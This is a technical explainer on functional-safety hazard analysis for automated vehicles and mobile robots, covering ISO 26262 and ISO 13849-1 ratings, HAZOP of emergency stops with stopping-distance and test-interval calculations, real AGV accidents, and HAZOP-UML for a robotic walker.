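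Exposure also depends on how finely a team divides the scenes. If the team split "beside moving traffic" into 20 equally common scenes, by weather, bend and time of day, each would cover 5% of operating time. Exposure would fall from E4 to E3, which would lower the drift's rating from ASIL B to ASIL A without any change in the vehicle. With 200 scenes, the rating would fall to QM. Bagschik and colleagues warn about this effect, which is one reason they kept their scenes coarse.

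### How a steering limit took over the strictest rating

The aFAS team went through the HARA several times, using two kinds of revision. In the first, which they call item refinement, they changed what the vehicle does. They had originally planned for it to drive around obstacles by using the right-hand lane of the motorway. They found this too difficult for the project's resources, so they restricted the driverless vehicle to the hard shoulder and the joining and leaving lanes, which removed a whole group of hazardous events.

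The second kind, safety refinement, keeps the vehicle's task the same but describes the hazardous events more precisely, so that the team can write safety goals that engineers can meet. A safety goal is a top-level requirement to prevent or limit a hazardous event. One of the first goals was that the vehicle must not cross the markings of the hard shoulder. The team rated this goal ASIL D, which put high demands on the lane-detection sensors and software as well as on the steering.

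The team then distinguished two ways the vehicle could cross the markings. If the steering turns beyond its permitted angle, the vehicle swings quickly across the motorway in an arc to the far guardrail, and other drivers can hardly avoid it (C3). If the steering stays within the permitted angle, the vehicle moves sideways slowly and drivers have time to react (C1 or C2).

The team wrote a new safety goal for the first case, requiring that the vehicle never steer beyond the specified limit. They moved the ASIL D rating to this goal and lowered the goal of staying within the markings to ASIL B.

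This trade helps the engineers because a steering limiter only compares an angle and its rate of change with fixed values, which is much simpler than recognising a lane marking in the rain. The aFAS team also made the drift itself less dangerous, whereas dividing scenes more finely can lower the rating without reducing the danger. But the B rating now depends on the limiter, because if it fails, a mistake in lane detection can again send the vehicle across the motorway.

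Even ASIL B was higher than some people in the project had expected. Before the project began, a group of its experts had underestimated how much work the control software and the display would need. On an ordinary truck, a misleading display matters less because the driver can see what the truck is doing. The aFAS vehicle has no driver, so the crew in the leading vehicle depends on the display.

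### Why obstacle detection was rated QM

The aFAS team gave its lowest rating to a failure to detect obstacles. In the event they analysed, a car has broken down on the hard shoulder and a person is standing between it and the approaching vehicle. The team expected severe but not fatal injuries because the approaching vehicle is so slow (S2). Obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and an obstacle between the two vehicles is rarer still (E2). The person can easily step aside (C1). The team expected no injuries to people sitting inside the broken-down car.

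The sum is 5, so the event would still be QM if any one of the three ratings were a class higher. A rise of two classes would change the result, even on a single scale. For example, if the person is kneeling to change a wheel and facing away, a team might choose C3 instead of C1, which brings the sum to 7, or ASIL A. If the team also expected the vehicle to crush the person to death against the car (S3), the sum would be 8, or ASIL B. The aFAS ratings don't cover someone who can't see the vehicle or can't move.

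A faster vehicle would also have a higher rating, since speed affects both how severe an injury is and how much time people have to escape. The QM rating applies to a vehicle that drives at 10 km/h on a hard shoulder, so another project can't simply copy it for its own obstacle detection.

A function rated QM is still required. The team kept a safety goal that the vehicle must detect people and other relevant obstacles and stop for them. Engineers can develop that function under normal quality management, without the extra methods and evidence that an ASIL requires.

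### Expert judgement, and control without a driver

Most of these numbers are expert opinion. The aFAS partners checked a few of the exposure ratings against their own investigations of, for example, how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder. The severity and controllability ratings came from the experts alone, who had between one year and more than ten years of experience. They extracted the vehicle's functions by hand from a written description, and in early rounds found they had missed some functions and defined others in contradictory ways. They warn that relying only on expert knowledge could lead a team to miss events and build an unsafe system.

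To check for missing events, the aFAS team had experts challenge each event and look for others that would require a new safety goal. This follows a proposal by Rolf Johansson, who considers a list probably complete when nobody can find any more such events. The team also challenged the ASIL ratings, because a complete list is of little use if its ratings are wrong.

Even so, their table contains an apparent inconsistency. They rated the collision with a car S2 for the display that shows the wrong mode, but S3 everywhere else in the table, although they described the collision in the same words. With the truck convoy, they chose C1 for the display and C2 elsewhere, again with the same written reason. Using the classes from the rest of the table would raise the display from ASIL A to ASIL B in both cases. The team may have had an unwritten reason for the difference, but a later reader can't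 check it.

Controllability is especially hard to judge when there is no driver. In an ordinary car, much of it depends on whether the driver can brake or steer to avoid harm. According to the aFAS analysis, controllability is generally very low in a driverless car with passengers, since nobody on board can take over. If the vehicle is empty, controllability depends on the people in the surrounding traffic. The C1 and C2 ratings for the lane drift therefore assume that those people will notice the vehicle and react well.

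A little arithmetic can make some of these judgements less subjective. For braking in Manual Mode, the team assumed a following driver 35 metres behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, this works out as follows:

- If the vehicle wrongly switches to Safe Halt, it brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 13.5 metres before the follower has slowed to the same speed, so this driver avoids a crash. A driver who follows much too closely may not. The team chose C2.
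- If the vehicle brakes as hard as the follower can, the follower loses the distance covered while reacting, which is 1.5 × 25 = 37.5 metres. Only 35 metres are available, so they collide. The team chose C3 for full braking.

The assumptions still come from experts, but unlike "easily able to recognise this and react", they are claims that another engineer can test, for instance by measuring how closely people follow trucks.

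### Which rules apply to robots in factories and warehouses

ISO 26262 is for road vehicles. Robots that carry goods around a factory or warehouse come under ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), or ISO 3691-4, which lists the "autonomous mobile robot" as an example. The standard excludes hazards that arise on public roads or in zones open to people without training. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor used by visitors would therefore need other rules, and ISO refers readers to its standard for personal care robots.

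In the automotive method, each project works out its own ratings, whereas ISO 3691-4 sets many of them in advance. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide from a German testing company, counts 27 safety functions in the 2020 edition, each with a main risk and a minimum performance level. ISO 13849-1 defines these levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), by how often the control system may fail dangerously. Braking and detecting people require level d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Parking brake control requires only level b.

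An older European standard required only that person detection generate a signal for stopping the truck. ISO 3691-4 applies the requirement to the whole vehicle, which must stop before it touches a stationary person. Engineers therefore have to assess the brakes together with the sensor, because even a perfect signal won't prevent a collision if the truck can't stop in time.

ISO 3691-4 can set these levels in advance partly because it also restricts the scene. In an example from TÜV Rheinland, a truck with more than half a metre of free space on both sides and ahead may drive at its rated speed while person detection is active. If detection is switched off, the truck is limited to 0.3 metres per second, and the area needs floor markings or extra warnings. A road vehicle's designers can't widen the motorway or mark out where people may walk, so they have to estimate how often a dangerous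 scene will occur.

But fixed levels leave gaps. TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition doesn't cover people who walk towards the truck or step into its path from the side. The edition also has no performance level for steering, although the aFAS team's only ASIL D event in driverless operation involved steering. A warehouse robot has no motorway beside it, but a sudden swerve in an aisle could still pin someone against a shelf. Even with fixed levels, designers must always define a machine's limits and identify its hazards, so that they notice anything the product standard leaves out, according to DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers.

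Where no product standard sets a level, designers can use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1. It asks three questions, each with two answers:

- **Severity:** is the injury slight and normally reversible (S1), or serious (S2)?
- **Exposure:** are people seldom or briefly in danger (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)? More than once every 15 minutes counts as F2, and so does more than a twentieth of the operating time.
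- **Avoidance:** can people get out of the way under certain conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1** | a | b | b | c |
| **S2** | c | d | d | e |

Suppose the crate-carrying warehouse robot could swerve without warning. It could break someone's leg badly enough to leave lasting damage (S2), and workers pass it every few minutes (F2). They might be able to jump clear in a wide aisle (P1), which gives level d, but not in a narrow one (P2), which gives level e.

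The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 gives more guidance on the last question. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists five factors. P2 applies if the danger arises too fast, people can't perceive it, or there is no space to escape. The other two, untrained users and a complicated machine, count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. For the robot's swerve, speed alone might justify P2 even in the wide aisle. If the designers consider the hazardous event itself unlikely, they can lower the result by one level, but they now have to justify this in writing.

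The two schemes use similar questions to rate different things. Under ISO 26262, designers rate a hazardous event, and the parts involved inherit the ASIL of the resulting safety goal. Under ISO 13849-1, they rate a safety function they have already chosen as the protection, such as stopping for a person. Bagschik and colleagues quote ISO 26262 as not allowing the HARA to count on safety mechanisms, even existing ones. But with the ISO 13849-1 risk graph, designers leave out only the function they are rating, and DGUV allows them to assume that independent safeguards, such as a mechanical guard, will work.

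A machinery-style rating can still be wrong if the team doesn't trace each malfunction to an event. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment*, Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues assessed a small wheeled robot for a building site in Montreal. They used four factors, including the probability of occurrence, to obtain a risk index from 1 to 6. They rated the injuries from a collision as major, with an index of 5, but those from "inability for the robot to stop" as minor, with an index of 3. A robot that can't stop is dangerous mainly because it may hit someone, so the two should have the same injury rating. Five of the dangers also have the same ratings on all four factors, yet four of them have an index of 2 and the fifth has 4, with no visible reason for the difference.

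The R15.08 series, the American standards for industrial mobile robots, divides the work according to what each party knows. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes three parts. The first is for the manufacturer, who designs the robot for a documented type of environment. The second is for whoever adapts robots to a particular site, alone or in a fleet. The third is for the company that uses the robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported that the third part completed the series.

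This division suits the method because a manufacturer can trace a malfunction as far as a vehicle-level hazard but can only guess at the scenes in a customer's building. Those scenes can change after the robot arrives. A3 (2026), the trade association behind the series, covers managing such changes in the third part. If a company moves its packing tables into the robot's aisle, people who used to pass the robot twice a day may now work beside it for hours. The robot's malfunctions stay the same, but exposure rises from F1 to F2, and a function that needed level c now needs level d.

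## What does the study reveal when the emergency stop fails?

Suppose the warehouse robot has a red button that anyone nearby can hit to stop it. Applying the guide words to this function gives malfunctions ranging from no braking to braking so hard that the load falls off. However, a team using the method can overlook a failed stop button if it considers only one failure at a time. The failed button harms nobody until someone needs it, and by then something else has usually gone wrong as well.

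### From the button to a standstill

The general standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines the emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce a danger. It must be available at all times and override all other machine functions in every operating mode. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart it. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), required a manual reset and a button that latches when pressed. ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025.

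ISO also requires that the stop create no additional hazards and work without further help from anyone. People should be able to press the button without first considering the consequences, so the designers have to consider them in advance, and a HAZOP is a good time to do so.

The emergency-stop equipment has three parts: input, processing and output. On the warehouse robot, the button opens a pair of electrical contacts, a safety controller detects the change, and the motors and brakes stop the robot. A failure in any part can keep the robot from stopping.

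The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways of stopping a machine, called stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a robot maker's manual, describes them in plain words, and wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a sensor maker's glossary, adds which of them may serve in an emergency:

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
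|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It cuts power to the motors at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | It slows down under control, then cuts the power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | It slows down under control and keeps the power on | On | No |

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. A mobile robot that uses it will keep rolling unless it has brakes that engage automatically when the power goes, usually with springs. Category 1 lets designers choose how hard the robot brakes, but the control electronics have to keep working until the robot has stopped.

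Suppose the designers choose category 1. The team could state the design intent like this:

- At any time and in any mode, one press of the button makes the robot start braking within 0.2 seconds.
- The robot slows down at 1.5 metres per second squared (m/s²), in a straight line and with its load in place.
- It then cuts power to the motors and stays still until someone resets the button and gives a separate start command.

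### The worksheet for the stop

The team uses the standard guide words, plus "unintended" for a stop that nobody asked for.

| Guide word | Malfunction | Possible cause | Vehicle-level hazard | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Robot doesn't brake | The button's contacts have welded together | Robot fails to stop | Anyone in its path |
| Late | Robot brakes after a delay | The controller is overloaded | Robot stops too late | Anyone in its path |
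| Less | Robot brakes weakly | Worn brakes, a wet floor, a ramp | Robot travels too far | Anyone in its path |
| More | Robot brakes too hard | The brakes engage at full force | Robot or its load tips over | Anyone beside or ahead of it |
| Part of | Only the wheels on one side brake | A cable to one brake has broken | Robot swerves | Someone standing beside its path |
| As well as | Robot also releases the clamp on its load | The clamp and motors share a power supply | Robot drops its load | Anyone beside it |
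| Other than | A different robot stops | Someone picked up the wrong remote control | Robot fails to stop | Anyone in its path |
| Unintended | Robot stops although nobody pressed the button | A loose wire, or a passing worker's sleeve | Robot stops without warning | Someone following close behind |
| Before | Robot moves off when someone releases the button, before any start command | An old start command is still in its memory | Robot moves without warning | Someone clearing an obstacle from under it |

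Four of these malfunctions ("no", "late", "less" and "other than") can all lead to the same collision with a person ahead, but they need different remedies. A second pair of contacts in the button would help against the "no" malfunction, but not against worn brakes.

Two of the less obvious rows, the clamp and the wrong remote control, match warnings from ISO. ISO notes that some equipment, such as magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece, may have to keep running after an emergency stop. It also warned in 2006 that people may confuse active and inactive controls when the devices can be disconnected.

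The last row resembles a real death at a water-bottling plant in December 2015. The plant's driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle, and resumed as soon as someone removed it. According to Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), investigators believe a 45-year-old dock coordinator reached under a forklift's raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic wrapping, and was probably outside the sensor's field. They think that once the plastic was gone, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

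In that case the robot restarted after its own sensor stopped it, not after an emergency stop. The manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the forklift still until someone reset it by hand. But strips of plastic often set off the alarm, so workers had to take this extra step for what was usually a minor problem. The investigators recommended training and spot checks. A HAZOP team that applied "before" to the restart could also have proposed a design change, such as requiring a manual restart after every obstacle. The current standard for driverless industrial trucks has a separate clause on avoiding automatic restart.

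### Working out whether the robot hits someone

The worksheet lists what can go wrong, but a team also has to know how much delay or loss of braking the robot can tolerate. Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and a person is standing 2 metres ahead when someone presses the button. The distance it needs to stop is

distance = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. The first term is the distance it covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With the values in the design intent, that is 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres.

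| Case | Delay | Braking | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.2 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.05 m | Stops 0.95 m short of the person |
| Half the braking | 0.2 s | 0.75 m/s² | 1.80 m | Stops 0.20 m short |
| 0.2 s more delay | 0.4 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.35 m | Stops 0.65 m short |
| Half the braking and 0.2 s more delay | 0.4 s | 0.75 m/s² | 2.10 m | Hits the person at about 0.4 m/s |
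| 1 s more delay | 1.2 s | 1.5 m/s² | 2.55 m | Hits the person at about 1.3 m/s |
| No braking | – | – | – | Hits the person at 1.5 m/s |

With one extra second of delay, the robot covers 1.8 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves 0.2 metres between it and the person. The square of its speed at impact is 1.5² − 2 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.65. Even though the brakes work perfectly, the robot hits the person at about 1.3 metres per second, compared with 1.5 metres per second before braking.

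By the same formula, the robot still stops short of the person with up to about 0.6 seconds of extra delay, or with braking as weak as about 0.66 m/s². Designers can use these limits as requirements. For example, the controller could measure deceleration at every ordinary stop and request maintenance well before it falls to 0.66 m/s².

A category 1 stop can easily delay braking by a full second. The designers might allow the robot one second to slow down under control before a timer cuts the power and spring brakes engage. If the controlled braking fails, the robot continues at full speed until the timer runs out and starts braking 1.2 seconds after the press, as in the fifth row of the table. Checking that the robot has begun to slow down, and cutting the power immediately if it hasn't, would remove most of this delay.

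The fourth row combines two deviations that are each harmless in this scene. Braking at half strength leaves only 0.2 metres to spare, which a delay of 0.13 seconds would use up. A team that applies one guide word at a time could judge both deviations acceptable and never calculate their combined effect.

All these figures are for a person who stands still and a button that has already been pressed. Someone walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second would cover 1.2 metres while it was stopping, so even a robot that works as designed would bump into them at low speed. A colleague who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and reach the button is too late, because the robot covers the 2 metres in 1.3 seconds. This delay is one good reason for ISO to class the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards. The robot's own detection of people has to prevent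 most collisions.

### When harder braking tips the load

Stronger brakes would shorten the stopping distance, but they can also topple a tall load. When the robot slows down, the load tends to tip forward over its front edge, while its weight holds it down. It starts to tip when

a > g × b/h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), h is the height of the load's centre of mass above the platform, and b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front edge. The mass cancels out, so a light stack tips as easily as a heavy one of the same shape.

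An evenly packed stack of crates 1.8 metres tall and 0.4 metres deep has its centre of mass 0.9 metres up and 0.2 metres behind the front edge, so it starts to tip at a deceleration of 9.81 × 0.2/0.9 = 2.2 m/s². The planned braking of 1.5 m/s² is safe. Braking at 3 m/s² would cut the stopping distance from 1.05 to 0.68 metres, but it would lift the back of the stack. Whether the stack then falls over depends on how long the braking lasts.

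The limit also depends on how people load the robot. If workers put the heaviest crates on top and raise the centre of mass to 1.3 metres, the stack starts to tip at about 1.5 m/s², the deceleration planned for emergency braking. A bump or a downward slope would lower the limit further. If the platform is slippery, the crates may slide off before they tip.

The same condition applies to the whole robot, with the front wheels as the edge. ISO's standard for driverless trucks therefore includes stability tests, and ISO covers speed and stability in one clause.

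Lowering the speed is often a better remedy than braking harder. At 1 metre per second, with the original brakes, the robot stops in 0.53 metres, about half the distance it needs at 1.5 metres per second. The lower speed also doesn't make the load more likely to tip, because the tipping limit depends on how hard the robot brakes, not on its speed.

### A failure that waits

On 24 May 2019 a worker was putting labels on pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that follows set routes. The vehicle's software had previously excluded her working area, but someone had changed it to treat the area as free. The vehicle put down a pallet of tiles there and pinned her between two pallets. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop on the back of the vehicle, "but it failed". The worker's hip was dislocated and broken, and she went to hospital.

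This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. The entry is based on record 116785.015 from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. It is unclear from the wording whether the button was broken, the vehicle didn't respond to it, or the coworker couldn't press it properly. It is also unclear how much a working stop would have helped, since the vehicle may already have pinned the worker when the coworker tried the button.

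If the stop was indeed broken, nobody had reason to notice until that afternoon. Such a failure is latent, meaning it stays unnoticed until someone needs the failed function. A robot with a broken stop button still delivers crates as usual, whereas other malfunctions tend to show during normal operation. For example, a robot with faulty steering drifts off its path, and someone calls a technician.

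A hazard analysis can easily miss latent failures. "No stop" injures someone only if the robot is already doing something dangerous, such as driving at a person it hasn't detected. The injury therefore requires two failures, and a team that discards combinations of failures, as Bagschik and colleagues did, could drop the event as too unlikely. But the two failures don't have to happen at the same moment, because a button that broke in March is still broken when the software goes wrong in October. Under ISO 26262, engineers return to latent faults later, when they assess the hardware, but by then the team may have missed the chance to set a safety goal for the stop.

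A team can avoid this by making the emergency part of the scene. It first assumes that the robot is driving towards someone and that a colleague has just pressed the button, then applies the guide words. "No stop" is then a single failure, which the team rates like any other. The same approach works for other functions that are used only when something goes wrong, such as the safe mode of a robot that helps patients walk.

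The team should also check whether one fault could cause both failures. If the same computer plans the robot's path and handles the stop signal, a crash could send the robot towards someone and disable the button at the same time. A software update could also do both. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors, lists unexpected program changes among the sources of contact injuries. A company that updates a robot's software should therefore test the emergency stop before putting the robot back to work.

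### Why the test interval matters

The only way to find a dead button before an emergency is to test it, or to have the robot test it automatically. If the stop fails at random at a constant rate, the chance that it is dead when someone needs it is approximately

failure rate × test interval / 2

Multiplying the failure rate by the test interval gives the chance that the stop fails between two tests. The formula divides this by two because a failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so on average it happens halfway through and stays hidden for the other half. The formula works as long as the result is small.

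Suppose a company has 50 robots, and the emergency stop fails on average once in ten years. If someone needs the stop on each robot once every five years, the fleet has ten real emergencies a year.

| Test interval | Chance that the stop is dead when needed | Failed emergency stops in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 20 | One every 2 years |
| One month | 1 in 240 | One every 24 years |
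| One week | 1 in 1,040 | One every 104 years |
| One day | 1 in 7,300 | One every 730 years |

The robots and their buttons are the same in every row. With yearly tests, two or three robots in the fleet have an emergency stop that doesn't work at any given time, and nobody knows which ones. Pressing the button at the start of each shift takes a few seconds and reduces the risk more than most hardware changes could.

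These figures assume that the test detects every kind of failure. Suppose workers press the button every day while the robot is parked and look for a warning light. This tests the contacts but not the brakes. If the test misses one failure in ten, the missed failures occur once in a hundred years on average and stay hidden for the rest of the robot's life. Over a ten-year life, the formula gives 0.01 × 10/2, or 1 in 20. The daily test is then about as good as a complete test once a year.

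A useful test therefore covers everything from the button to the wheels. Someone presses the button while the robot is moving with a typical load and measures how far it travels before stopping. This takes longer than the quick test, so a company might do the quick test every day and the full one every month. OSHA tells inspectors to check that maintenance plans identify the critical components and set how often to inspect and test them.

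### How the aFAS team rated "no stop"

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* lists "no stop" as a malfunction of Safe Halt, the roadworks vehicle's stopping mode, and rates it in four scenes:

| Scene | S | E | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convoy of trucks is passing in the next lane | 2 | 4 | 2 | ASIL B |
| Cars are passing in the next lane | 3 | 4 | 1 | ASIL B |
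| A person is standing between the vehicle and a stopped car | 2 | 2 | 1 | QM |
| People are sitting in the stopped car | 0 | 2 | 3 | QM |

Since Safe Halt doesn't use lane or object perception, a vehicle that fails to stop can drift into traffic without detecting it. In the last row, the people in the car can do almost nothing to avoid the collision (C3), but the event is rated QM because the team expected no injuries (S0).

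The aFAS team could treat "no stop" as a single malfunction because it analysed each operating mode separately. The analysis starts with the vehicle already in Safe Halt, whatever the reason, so the team didn't need a second failure to explain why the vehicle had to stop. From these four events the team derived the safety goal that the vehicle must always be able to slow to a standstill.

The ratings may still understate the risk when the vehicle enters Safe Halt because it has left its operating limits. Something has already gone wrong by then, whereas a vehicle that enters Safe Halt at startup or during a mode change is probably standing still or behaving normally. But the ratings for the first two scenes are based on the same slow sideways drift as in Follow Mode. If the vehicle entered Safe Halt because its steering was swinging from side to side, it might move into the next lane faster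 than that.

During tests, a driver on board could also stop the vehicle with the foot brake, which works by air pressure and doesn't depend on the automation. This backup is unavailable when the vehicle drives with no one on board, which is when a failure of the automatic stop matters most.

### Testing the depot study

The 2026 study *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* analyses delivery vans that drive themselves between a depot's parking, washing, charging and loading areas. Sensors cover the whole floor, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. An operator can stop any van from a control screen, and workers on the floor can press buttons that stop every van within 10 metres.

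The analysts used their four guide words to list eight hazards. The last, H8, is an unavailable emergency stop, with "no intervention on critical fault". It involves two failures, a critical fault and an emergency stop that doesn't work. The analysts kept it in the list, so they avoided the mistake of discarding a latent failure because it causes harm only in combination with another failure.

They rated the emergency stop and the radio link between the computer and the vans in three scenarios:

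| Scenario | Emergency stop | Radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mph, restricted access for people | QM | QM |
| 10 to 25 mph, restricted access | ASIL A | QM |
| 10 to 25 mph, people can walk anywhere | ASIL C | ASIL A |

The increase makes sense, because a van at 25 mph can kill someone and people on foot have little chance to avoid it. But two speeds and two kinds of access give four scenarios, and the table of ratings leaves out the one where vans drive slowly among people who can walk anywhere. Many depots might want to start that way, since it needs no fences.

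The ratings also don't fit together. The stop command seems to reach the van over the same radio link as the path, because the van's communication system has to receive both. In the third scenario, a stop rated ASIL C therefore depends on a link rated ASIL A and brakes rated ASIL B. Both should normally inherit the stop's rating, unless independent parts share the stop function. The analysts plan to assign requirements to individual parts later, so they may still correct this.

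Their reason for rating the brakes lower is weak. They argue that the van's automatic emergency braking gives some control over the situation even without the central computer. That helps if the computer or the radio fails, but if the brakes themselves fail, automatic emergency braking fails too.

A van that loses the radio link is supposed to stop by itself, but it waits three seconds before braking. In that time it covers about 20 metres at 15 mph, not the 10 that the analysts calculated, and about 34 metres at 25 mph. Braking from 15 mph then adds more than 5 metres, even at a firm 4 m/s². Until the van stops, pressing the emergency stop may have no effect, because the command can't reach the van. The automatic stop could justify a lower rating for the link, but the distance the van travels first weakens that argument.

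Reacting after fewer missing messages looks like a fairly simple remedy. The van is meant to receive ten messages a second, and it reacts only after about 30 are missing. To stop within 10 metres from 15 mph, again braking at 4 m/s², it would have to start braking after about 0.65 seconds, or six missing messages.

The buttons' 10-metre range causes a similar problem. In the study's high-speed scenarios, a van needs more than 10 metres to stop. If a van at that speed is driving straight at the worker who presses the button, it is either too far away to receive the command or too close to stop in time. The van's own sensors may not help, since their range is also 10 metres.

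The list of hazards also has no entry for a van that stops when nobody wants it to. A van that stops after six missing messages is safer when the link has failed, but it will also stop more often because of brief interference. A team can't choose a sensible timeout without knowing what an unwanted stop could do in that depot. For example, a human-driven service vehicle might run into the back of the van, or a worker might walk out among moving vans to restart it.

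### When stopping is itself unsafe

Engineers usually treat a standstill as the safe state for a ground robot, and often design it to stop whenever a signal is missing. Many failures that would have led to "no stop" then lead to an unwanted stop instead. This makes the robot safer in an empty aisle, but can make it more dangerous in front of a fire exit, where a stopped robot may block people's escape.

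The aFAS ratings for unwanted braking range from no hazard on the hard shoulder to ASIL D, the highest level, on the motorway. If the vehicle brakes fully at motorway speed and its anti-lock system fails as well, the wheels lock, nobody can steer it, and it may leave its lane. That event has the highest rating on all three scales.

The aFAS team also considered an intermediate case, in which the vehicle stops in a lane where traffic joins or leaves the motorway. The team rated this QM because it expected other drivers to be able to avoid a collision in general (C0). C0 seems generous for the joining lane, where drivers are speeding up and looking over their shoulders for a gap. With C1, the sum would be 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, or ASIL A.

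When a robot stops in a warehouse or factory, people approach it. In June 2021 a worker in Missouri was attending to a stalled guided vehicle when a second one hit and broke the worker's leg, according to RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, a copy of a report to OSHA. A HAZOP of the stalled vehicle alone could have classed the stall as an operating nuisance, because the danger came from the rest of the fleet. The team needs to ask what the other robots do when one stops, and whether they slow down near it.

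Sudden stops can also injure people who ride on a machine. In 2024, an industrial truck operator fell and broke a hip when the emergency stop engaged (RecallCheck, *Medline Industries Distribution Center*), and another broke a hip when a truck malfunctioned and stopped suddenly (RecallCheck, *USPS Airmail Facility*). Neither truck was a robot, but a robot that carries people, or that people lean on, could throw them in the same way. The team can get a rough first estimate by treating the rider as a tall load in the tipping formula, although people can lose their balance under much gentler braking.

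A robot that stops while pressing someone against a wall may keep them trapped. In the 2019 accident, a working emergency stop might have prevented further crushing but left the worker between the pallets. ISO says that an emergency stop must not impair the release of trapped people, and that on some machines it can also reverse the movement. However, a reversing robot could hit someone standing behind it. A simpler solution is a manual brake release, so that coworkers can push the robot back.

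Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt halfway. A robot that stops while lifting a crate onto a shelf may leave it balanced on the edge. In a *Physical AI Safety* article on robots that lose permission to act mid-task, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that companies define and approve in advance how a robot should leave each action. The test is to withdraw permission at random moments and compare the robot's behaviour with the plan.

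A robot should respond differently to losing permission than to an emergency. If it stops on its own, because of a weak radio signal for example, it can often finish lowering the crate or roll clear of a doorway first. When a person presses the button, the robot has no information about why, and any extra movement could injure someone, so it should normally stop at once. The HAZOP team can still use the random-moment test for the emergency stop. The team goes through the robot's task step by step, assumes that someone presses the button at each step, and asks what the crate, the people nearby and the other robots would do next.

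## How are guide words applied to robots that work beside people?

A list of a robot's functions describes what the robot should do but not what people do. Suppose a robotic walker helps a patient stand up, and its functions are to sense the patient's grip and to raise the handlebar. A team can apply every guide word to both functions and still miss that the patient could fall by starting to stand before the walker is in place or by letting go halfway up, even if the walker works correctly.

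HAZOP-UML, which Guiochet and colleagues developed at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, also covers what the person does. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard set of diagrams for describing software and other systems. The analyst uses three kinds of UML diagram to show what the person and the robot do together, then applies guide words to the elements of each diagram.

The main example is a real walker called MIRAS, designed for elderly care centres. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar, and it helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. It also monitors their heartbeat and fatigue and sends an alarm if it detects a problem.

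### One task in three diagrams

A use case diagram shows the tasks that people carry out with the robot, and the analyst lists the conditions for each task. Before MIRAS helps a patient stand up, for example, the patient must be sitting down and the robot must be in front of them. The patient must hold both handles throughout. The analyst then applies each guide word to each condition. Applying "no" to "the robot is in front of the patient" gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and the extra effort could make them fall. With six guide words and nine conditions, the analyst has 54 deviations to consider for this task.

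A sequence diagram shows the order in which the person and the robot act on each other. UML calls each step a message, and in HAZOP-UML a message can be a push or a grip as well as a spoken command or a button press. To stand up with MIRAS, the patient grips the handles, the robot detects the grip, and the patient applies force to the handles to start the movement. Using the guide word "before", the analyst could consider what happens if the patient puts their weight on the handles before the robot has detected their grip. The analyst also applies guide words to a message's timing, its sender and receiver, any condition attached to it, and its content, which in this example is the amount of force.

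A state machine diagram shows the robot's modes and what makes it change from one to another. When MIRAS detects a physiological problem, it goes into an alarm state and sends an alarm. Applying the guide word "late" here means that the alarm is delayed, so the patient could collapse before the staff know anything is wrong.

Guiochet recommends drawing the robot as a single unit, without its internal parts, and making a separate sequence diagram for each variation of a task. For instance, one diagram might show a patient releasing the handles while standing up. The analyst can then use that diagram to consider what the robot should do next.

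### A battery that runs out halfway

One condition for standing up is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient stand and later sit down again. The MIRAS worksheet has two rows for it, shown here as columns:

| | Guide word "no" | Guide word "other than" |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The charge is too low, but the robot starts the task | The charge is high enough, but the robot judges it too low |
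| Effect on the task | The robot stops while the patient is standing up or walking | The robot refuses to start |
| Effect on the patient | Loses their balance or falls | Is confused |
| Severity | Severe | None |
| Possible causes | Hardware or software failure; mistake in the specification | The same |
| Recommendation | Work out the worst-case power consumption beforehand, and use the lower bound of the estimated charge | None |
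| Remark | If the robot stops while the patient is standing up, they will most probably fall back onto the seat | – |
| Hazard | Patient falls because of an imbalance caused by the robot | – |

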